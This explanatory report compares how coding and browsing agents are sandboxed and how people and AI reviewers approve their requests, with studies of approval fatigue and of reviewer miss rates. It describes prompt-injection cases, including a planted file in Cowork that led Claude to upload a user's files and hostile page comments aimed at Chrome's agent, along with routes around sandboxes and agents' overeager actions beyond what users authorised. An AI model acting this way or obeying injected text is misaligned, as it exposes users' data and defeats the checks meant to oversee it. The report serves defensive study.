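| Baseline | On by default. Commands can write to the project but have no network | Off by default. When on, commands can write to the project but have no network | On by default. Commands can write to the project, except Git's own files, but have no network |
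| What triggers a request | The agent needs the network, a file outside the project, or a command outside the sandbox | A command contacts a new host, or the agent wants to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox | The agent needs more access for a command or web fetch |
| Reviewer | Stored rules, then the user or a second agent | Stored rules, then the user or an AI model | Stored rules, then the user |
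| Scope | A command, a type of action or a network destination | A host, or a command with no sandbox | One host or all hosts, one folder or nearly the whole disk, or a command with no sandbox |
| Lifetime | One action or the session, unless the user writes a lasting rule | The session or indefinitely, or one command in auto mode | One action, one thread or indefinitely |
| After a refusal | If the second agent refuses, the first must find a safer way or ask the user | The command fails, and the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox | Zed advises the user to have the agent ask for less |

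Codex has separate settings for what the sandbox allows and when the agent must ask for approval. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox mode can be read-only, allow writes within the workspace, or give full access. The approval policy can require approval for every command outside a trusted set, require it only before the agent goes outside the sandbox, or turn off prompts.

Turning off prompts has opposite effects depending on the sandbox mode. With the workspace sandbox, the agent is limited to the access it already has, because nobody can approve more. This suits jobs that run unattended. With full access, the agent can do anything the user can without asking. A single slider from "cautious" to "autonomous" would hide this difference. Codex has a third setting for who reviews requests, and changing the reviewer doesn't change the sandbox.

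Users can approve a Codex action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI (2026). According to a change note in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/app-server-protocol*, a copy of Codex's code, each network approval covers one combination of host, protocol and port. So several simultaneous downloads from the same server produce only one prompt.

When Zed's agent requests access beyond its sandbox, it must give a reason, which the user sees in the prompt, although a hijacked agent can invent one. The user can grant access for one action, for the current thread (one conversation with the agent), or always. Access for one action suits an unfamiliar command, while access for the thread suits a package host that the agent will probably need again. "Always" saves the grant in the user's settings, where it stays after the task is over. A padlock icon shows the sandbox's current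 state.

The three products also treat Git differently. Git keeps a project's history in a folder called `.git`, which can also hold hooks, small programs that run automatically when somebody commits a change. Codex and Zed make the whole folder read-only for sandboxed commands. Claude Code blocks writes only to the hooks and configuration, so its agent can still commit. In Zed, even permission to write to the whole disk excludes Git's files, so the user must either make the commit or approve a command that runs without the sandbox. Zed's rule is stricter, but it may lead some users to give up the sandbox for routine commits.

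Running a command outside the sandbox is the widest of these grants, since it gives the command all of the user's access. Some tools require it, such as Docker, which runs programs in containers and doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. But in Claude Code, developers can easily grant it by accident, because a rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox without another prompt. A strict mode turns these retries off.

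If the sandbox can't start, for example because Bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, though a setting makes it exit instead. Zed may also run the command unprotected and put a warning in the output. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's guide to permission profiles. Refusing is the better default because people who believe they have a sandbox are likely to approve more commands and watch the agent less closely.

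Codex can also run on OpenAI's servers, where it uses a form of privilege dropping. A setup phase with network access installs the libraries that the project lists. OpenAI then removes any secrets that the setup used, and the agent starts work offline. The agent never has to ask for a library on the project's list. If it later needs another one, it can't download it unless the user has turned on internet access for that environment.

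### How many requests the sandbox avoids

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It didn't report the number of prompts or users, and its engineers may work differently from other developers. A large drop is still plausible, because Claude Code previously asked before making changes or running most commands, and most steps in a programming task involve only the project's files.

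OpenAI's figures also support this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in fourteen, would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. This proportion depends on the work and the user's sandbox settings. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 84%, which measures the fall in prompts relative to an earlier system.

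One interruption in fourteen actions is still a lot for an agent that works for hours. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to full access to avoid the interruptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had instead approved all commands beginning with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python program outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, the same loophole as in Deno.

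OpenAI recommends widening the sandbox slightly to cover routine work, such as by adding a neighbouring project's folder, and keeping rules as specific as "run the tests". OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that broad rules often remove the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard. A baseline that is slightly too small can therefore give the agent more access than a larger one would, if users add broad rules to compensate.

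### Claude Cowork: one folder and a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Its users are much less likely than programmers to understand a shell command, so Anthropic decided not to rely on them to judge whether one should run. The user chooses a folder, and Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access that folder and a folder of Claude's settings, but none of the user's other files. The user's stored credentials stay outside it.

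Choosing the folder grants access to it, as with a trusted file picker. Cowork can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. The last option is useful for an agent that sorts documents, although the agent could still overwrite a file's contents. Company administrators can limit which folders employees share.

This is stricter than Claude Code's sandbox, which lets commands read most of the disk by default. A hijacked Cowork agent could still damage everything in the chosen folder, and it could also reach any online accounts the user connects.

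In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no part of the system could grant an exception for a single command. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside so that it could still respond and help fix the problem, but kept the code the agent runs inside. The company says the move had minimal effect on security.

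Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. These servers now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine doesn't limit what they do.

The isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring for suspicious activity inside the virtual machine, which appears to that software as a single program. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

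### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a project contained its own Claude Code settings, which can include commands to run automatically. Claude Code read those settings at startup and ran the commands before showing the trust prompt. Those commands could therefore run even if a developer had opened a stranger's project only to read the code.

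Anthropic fixed all three by making the tool wait until the user accepts the prompt before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet.

After a user accepts the prompt, the project's settings can make Claude Code run commands automatically outside the sandbox, with all of the user's access. The settings can also exempt other commands from the sandbox, although those still go through the normal approval process. Before version 2.1.285, a project could also turn retries outside the sandbox back on after a user had turned them off in their own settings. Companies can now make Claude Code ignore project settings that loosen the sandbox.

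The command sandbox also doesn't cover other parts of Claude Code, including its built-in file-editing tools and any local MCP servers. Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the sandbox when nobody is there to approve Claude Code's actions.

### An allowed host that accepted uploads

Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its proxy always allowed connections to them. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. Hidden instructions in the file led Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only where the data was going.

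Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in a list of allowed hosts as a "capability grant", which covers every function the host offers. It had thought of its own list as the places the agent could contact, but allowing Anthropic's servers had also allowed uploads to anyone's account on them.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and blocks any request without that session's own token, including requests that use somebody else's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

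This fix works because Anthropic knows which requests Cowork should be making to its servers. Writing such rules for every other host is much harder. The npm registry in the earlier example accepts new packages as well as serving existing ones, so approving a prompt for one download also opens a route that could be used to send out stolen data. Anthropic warns of the same risk in allowing `github.com`. The web version of Claude Code allows narrower access to GitHub through a proxy outside the sandbox, which holds the real credential and attaches it only after checking details such as whether the agent is pushing code to the right branch. This limits a grant to one kind of action on a host, but somebody has to build and maintain a proxy for each service.

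Anthropic also says that the part of its sandboxes it had written itself failed in this case, while the standard parts, such as the virtual machine software, did not.

### Files that run outside the sandbox later

The sandbox no longer confines the agent's code once the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Sometimes the code can run without the developer starting it. Zed warns that some language servers, the programs that check code while a developer types, automatically run parts of the project. Some terminals also run Git each time they display a new command prompt, which can start programs named in a project's Git settings.

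All three products protect some of the files that other programs run or apply automatically. Codex makes `.git` and its own settings folders read-only. Claude Code protects a longer list, including its own settings, the files that a terminal runs when it opens, and the settings folders of code editors. Developers can't exempt any of these files without turning off the file limits completely.

On Linux, these lists can miss files created during a session. Zed fixes its restrictions when the sandbox starts, so an agent can create a new Git repository inside the project and control its settings. Claude Code's wider sandbox doesn't reliably protect copies of sensitive files created during the session. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox checks each write as it happens, so it covers new files too.

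No list can protect the project's ordinary source code, because the agent's job is to change it. Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them and turning off language servers that run project code. Developers could also build and test the project inside a container, so that the code stays confined after the agent finishes. This is less convenient, and it only postpones the problem if they later install the finished program on their computer.

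### Paths that change after approval

A file path can come to refer to a different location. Many systems support symbolic links, which redirect one path to another. An agent that can write to a folder can replace a subfolder with a link to a place it has no permission to change. If a user approves access to the subfolder, the sandbox might open whatever the link points to.

Zed's developers considered an attack that changes where the approved path points after the user clicks "allow" but before the sandbox starts. The gap usually lasts only a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying and has to succeed only once. Zed avoids the problem by opening the approved folder and holding a file descriptor for it. The descriptor works as a capability and keeps referring to the same folder even if the path later points elsewhere. If the path no longer points to that folder, Zed doesn't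 run the command. Cowork handles a related problem by following any links before it checks whether a path is inside the shared folder.

Zed can't fully guarantee this protection on Windows. Its sandbox there runs in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which reaches files on the Windows drive through something like a network connection, so a descriptor held on the Linux side may not keep referring to the same Windows file. Zed's developers haven't managed to exploit this in testing, but they found no documentation that rules it out, so the editor shows a warning for projects stored on the Windows drive.

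## People and AI models as reviewers of agents' requests

A sandbox spares developers most approval prompts, and until recently they nearly always answered the rest themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an AI model as the reviewer instead, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making this the default in Claude Code. Anthropic argued that people approve almost everything, including commands that would do serious damage.

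### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

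143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve a command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had blocked, so adding every tester as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, and research on habituation to browser warnings found a similar decline. But people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them, so part of the drop may have occurred because the late prompts went mostly to less careful testers.

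### From the test environment to real work

The testers had no code or customers to protect, which probably made them less careful than developers working on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands either reviewer blocked, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product. These doubts can't plausibly explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but an experienced developer guarding a production server might do much better than 13.6%.

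In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic contrasts this with how users respond to plans, the outlines of work that Claude presents before starting. Users reject 39% of plans, so they clearly read some of what Claude shows them. But someone can reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejection rate is little evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

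Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users may have chosen manual approval for their riskier work, though, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

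### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

People who check the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer can study a code change for as long as they want, but approving a command means predicting what it will do while in the middle of other work.

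Among respondents who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

People reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. The sample wasn't representative, and the researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast.

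### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

Results are more favourable to human reviewers in a public browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays and found that the average player caught about two thirds of the threats.

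About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were looking for them. Someone who expects every third command to be an attack will check much more carefully than a developer who may not see one for months. The players' vigilance also led them to block `rm -rf dist/`, an ordinary way to delete old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

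The game is more useful for comparing types of threat. Players missed 12% of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored cloud credentials. They most often missed `npm run analyze`, approving it 65% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside address, and players could see this in the agent's log just above the prompt.

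### Commands that hide their effects

A reviewer can't judge some commands from their text alone, however attentive they are. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally clears old build files and builds a program again. A file called the Makefile determines what the "clean" step deletes, which is only the build folder in one project but the source code and the project's history in another.

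*Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in a container with no network connection, then showing an AI reviewer which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state. In tests where a harmless-looking tool hid the damage, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The method can't undo anything that happens outside the container, such as an email or a payment.

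Unclear prompts have contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking.

### Standing rules that approve too much

People who tire of permission prompts often write rules that answer them in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python or Node, which can run any code the agent writes. OpenAI found that its own staff also wrote such rules. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks off.

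Auto mode suspends such broad rules and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules, such as one that allows only `npm test`, still apply.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a project's history. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those that look old. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's current documentation describe what happens next:

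1. Claude Code looks for a stored rule that matches the command. A rule can block it, allow it or send it to the user.
2. If no rule applies, Claude Code checks whether the action only reads information or edits ordinary files in the project folder. It lets most such actions through without review.
3. Deleting branches is neither, so the request goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block, it considers the request again and reasons about it at length.
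4. In that reasoning, it compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. It should block this deletion, because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
5. The agent receives a reason for the refusal and instructions to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

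The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, which keeps out instructions injected into a web page or file. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

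This leaves the classifier without some of the facts it needs. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since supplied a few facts by other means. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

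Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to upload changes until that person lifts the ban. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code drops old messages to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a stored rule for anything that matters. The user has to name the branch when allowing the agent to overwrite its history, so "You can force-push" isn't enough, and the permission normally covers one action.

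### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex can send requests for access beyond the sandbox to Auto-review, a second agent that reviews them in place of the user. It applies a written policy against leaking private data, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing damage that is hard to undo.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about what the reviewer sees. Its Auto-review reads a shortened record of the session, which includes the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning. Auto-review can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore find out who owns job abc123, but text an attacker has planted in a tool's output can also reach it.

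Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. According to OpenAI, the user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. Auto-review also examines the retry and can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, Auto-review refused 7 of the 720 requests it received. The agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in the other three.

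### How often the AI reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one, and the companies measured these errors on very different material. In the table, an "overeager" action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised because the agent is trying to help.

| Reviewer and source | What it judged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic, March 2026) | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
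| Auto mode (same source) | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode (same source) | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode (Anthropic, August 2026) | 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | Missed 11% |
| Auto mode (same source) | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026) | Real requests inside OpenAI | Refused 0.9% |
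| Auto-review (same source) | Artificial overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review (same source) | Artificial prompt injections aimed at stealing data or running code | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most informative for everyday work because the actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least precise. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't give permission to overwrite the branch's history.

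Both companies' testers have also misled these reviewers into approving things they should have refused.

Anthropic commissioned another comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude models ran without a reviewer, so the result reflects the models' own resistance and provides little evidence about auto mode. For the OpenAI model in the test, the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the drop may not be entirely due to the reviewer.

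### When the request doesn't state the limits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", each with a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the list. Some of these never reached the classifier, because the agent edited a file in the project folder instead of running a command, but the classifier still passed 70% of those it did review. The researchers emphasize that this was a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from ordinary work.

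In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions that its own agent proposed, compared with 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to answer and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a refusal.

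The most likely reason for these failures is that the reviewers lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that did not appear in the request or in anything the tools had returned. A person with only the same information would also have had to guess.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, for instance that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to one particular project. They gave the reviewers the same actions again:

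| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Same actions, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Same actions, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the earlier percentages because the reviewers don't always make the same decision twice. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. This is a strong argument for writing down the limits at the start, though the researchers took the sentences stating them from the answer key, and few users would describe the limits so completely.

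Some of Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. In one run, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its stated reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A reviewer that finds the user hasn't permitted an action should not approve it just because the damage would be modest.

### Why most blocks are false alarms

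Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 10 of which are dangerous. The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 safe calls, which is about 40. The table shows what happens at the two detection rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| | Detects 13.6%, like the testers | Detects 89%, like auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls blocked | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous calls that pass | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Safe calls blocked | 40 | 40 |
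| Share of blocks that are false alarms | 97% | 82% |

Even with the better reviewer, four in five blocked calls are safe, because safe calls outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. If 100 of the calls were dangerous instead of 10, it would block 89 of them and about 40 safe ones, and the share of blocked calls that are safe would fall to 31%.

The 0.4% comes from the work of Anthropic's staff in or before March 2026, while the detection rates come from the commands staged for testers. The experiment gave no false-block rate for people, so the table uses auto mode's rate for them. The 10 dangerous calls are an assumption. Of those 10, 1.7 would pass instead of 1.1 at the 17% miss rate from real overeager actions, and more than five would pass at the 54% miss rate from the ambiguous tasks.

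False alarms matter less if the agent can respond to them. It would have to try another approach after each of the 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, which usually takes one more attempt. If each block went to a person, that person would see about 49 warnings, 40 of them mistaken, and would soon learn to dismiss them.

### Which decisions to leave to people

There are strong reasons not to ask people about every action. They miss more as the number of prompts grows, they block useful work when they try to be vigilant, and many eventually write a broad rule or turn the checks off. A reviewer that catches 83% of overeager actions is a clear improvement for the quarter of sessions that would otherwise have no reviewer.

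But Anthropic said in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. When the classifier errs, it typically misjudges what the user agreed to, which only the user knows. Some mistakes are also so harmful that even a small miss rate is too high.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, includes interviews with several engineers who already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all coding but reads any comment that Claude drafts on a colleague's work before it is sent. Evan Magnussen of Garner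 Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

Asking people less often may not be enough to improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model handled routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven that went beyond the request. That group did no better, blocking 53.9% of the seven.

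Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two groups saw prompts that described each action in plain language, their sessions took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

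A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When later prompted, people approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, and the group blocked only about 40% of such actions overall. The categories may have been too broad, since few people want to forbid all spending or allow all of it. A limit tied to the task, such as "spend only on the airport ride", would have ruled out the $25 lounge pass that most people who were asked about it approved.

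The information shown in the prompt may also matter. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. The researchers suggest that agents preview an action's effects in a similar form, but nobody has yet tested whether this improves developers' decisions.

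## Chrome's browsing agent: adding websites as a task needs them

The AI reviewers in Claude Code and Codex mostly check commands. A browsing agent needs a reviewer for websites, because it works in a browser where the user may already be signed in to a bank, a mailbox and an employer's systems. Google's browsing agent, auto browse, lets Gemini scroll, click and type in Chrome for the user. In December 2025 Google published a design in which the agent starts with a few websites and a separate check decides whether to add more, but it first released only part of it.

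### Why an agent weakens the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy stops a web page from reading pages on other origins, such as a bank statement in the next tab. It covers only automated transfers. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who copies a number from one site and pastes it into another doesn't violate the policy, because the user chose to move the data.

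A browsing agent is software, but it reads pages and types into them much as a user does, and it keeps what it has read in its history when it moves to the next site. The browser's ordinary checks don't apply because no script has crossed from one origin to another. An injected instruction can therefore get the agent to carry data between sites, which a malicious script can't do. The agent also has ambient authority on every site where the user is signed in.

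An agent can leak data even without an attack. Suppose a page displays part of another site in a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page in a text box on it. If the summary includes the frame's contents, the agent has passed one site's data to another without being asked to. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent) and six models, mainly on artificial pages, and found leaks both with and without attacks.

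Confining the agent to one site would prevent this, but it would also rule out much of what people want it to do, such as comparing prices or ordering the ingredients for a recipe.

### Two sets of sites and a gate

Google's design is called Agent Origin Sets. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins that Chrome keeps for each session:

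- On read-only origins, the agent can read the content but can't click or type.
- On read-writable origins, it can do both.

The planning model can't add an origin to either set by itself. It proposes the origin, and a gate decides whether it is relevant to the user's request. In the terms used for other systems, the gate is the reviewer, the scope of each grant is one origin, and the lifetime is the session. Parker doesn't describe a step that removes an origin once the agent has finished with it.

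The gate doesn't receive web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. It is a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that checks each action the planner proposes and can veto any that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action. Anthropic similarly kept tool results away from auto mode's classifier.

Once the gate has admitted a site, the browser can enforce the limits without relying on a model's judgement. For example, it can withhold content from origins outside the sets, so the planner cannot misuse it.

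### From a recipe to a shopping basket

Parker mentions collecting ingredients on one site and filling a basket on another. Under the full design, with the confirmations that Google describes for auto browse, such a task would go roughly like this:

1. The user opens a recipe and asks Gemini to order the ingredients from a supermarket. Gemini presents a plan, and the user clicks "Start Task".
2. The agent reads the recipe. The page also contains advertisements in frames from other origins. Those origins have nothing to do with the task, so Chrome leaves the frames out of what it sends to the model.
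3. The planner proposes opening the supermarket's site, which is in neither set. The gate compares the site with the user's request and approves it. Chrome adds the site to the read-writable set, because the agent will have to search and click there.
4. If the user isn't signed in to the supermarket, Chrome asks before using a saved password. The password manager fills it in, and the model never has direct access to it.
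5. The agent puts the ingredients in the basket, and the critic checks each action.
6. At the checkout, the agent stops, and the user presses the buy button.

Suppose a comment under the recipe tells the agent to open the user's webmail and copy a message. The planner might follow this instruction, but the gate should block it, since ordering groceries doesn't require email. If the comment named a bank instead, Chrome would also ask the user to confirm, because it keeps a list of sensitive sites that the agent can't open without permission.

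Just opening a page can leak data. A hijacked agent could add the user's phone number to the end of a web address, and the site's owner would receive it as soon as the page loaded. Chrome therefore uses a fixed rule that allows the model to write only known, public addresses. When a page tries to send the agent to a new origin, the critic also checks the move.

The sets don't restrict which data goes where within them, so anything the agent has read during the task can go to any site in the read-writable set. If the user had asked Gemini to take the shopping list from an email, a malicious product review on the supermarket's site could include instructions to paste the rest of the email there. Both sites would be relevant to the task, so the gate wouldn't block this.

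### What Google released first

Parker wrote that the first version was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. Google wanted to see how real tasks ran into the limits before adjusting them.

Without a read-only set, Chrome can't limit the agent to reading the recipe site while letting it act on the supermarket's site. An instruction hidden in a comment could then lead the agent to try to post a reply on the recipe site, and only the critic or a confirmation could prevent it. The code published by Chromium (2025) is consistent with this account, since the data attached to a task has a field for added writable origins but none for read-only ones. That field covers only the main page, not the frames inside it.

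Auto browse launched in January 2026. At the time, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the final button themselves to buy something or post on social media. The feature has since spread to Android. It came first to paying subscribers in the United States, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026), and had reached subscribers in India by October, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026).

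### What Chrome does now

According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome restricts the agent to websites and actions relevant to the task. The page doesn't mention separate sets of sites the agent can read and sites it can act on. The user approves the plan, but Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. This differs greatly from ordinary site permissions, where the user allows or denies each site's request.

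| Step | What Google says Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Starting a task, sending a message, submitting a form, changing the user's data, scheduling an event | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Opening a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Signing in with a saved password | Asks for permission, which the user can later withdraw for each site |
| Completing a payment, accepting terms of service, creating an account | May ask the user to take over |
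| Using a site where the user is already signed in | Lists no separate confirmation |

The last row matters most for the blast radius, because people stay signed in to many sites for months. The confirmations aren't certain to work either, since Google warns that the agent may complete a purchase without permission. Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection, but research on approval fatigue gives little reason to expect people to watch closely for long.

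In Chromium's public code, each task has a list of origins the agent may visit without further checks. Chromium's developers note that Google's server, the model or the user can add origins to the list. Sensitive sites have a separate list, so the agent still needs the user's approval to visit a sensitive site that has been judged relevant to the task. Chrome stores that approval so the user doesn't have to give it twice.

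The default settings are less reassuring. In one published version of Chromium, the general control on moves between origins and the prompts for sensitive sites were on, but the setting that makes Chrome confirm a move to a new origin was off. Another setting, also on, let the agent's own tool requests add new origins implicitly. With those defaults alone, the agent could apparently reach an ordinary new site without a relevance check in the browser. Google can change such settings remotely and may run the check on its servers, so the defaults don't prove that users go without it, but they leave it uncertain how much of the December design is in use.

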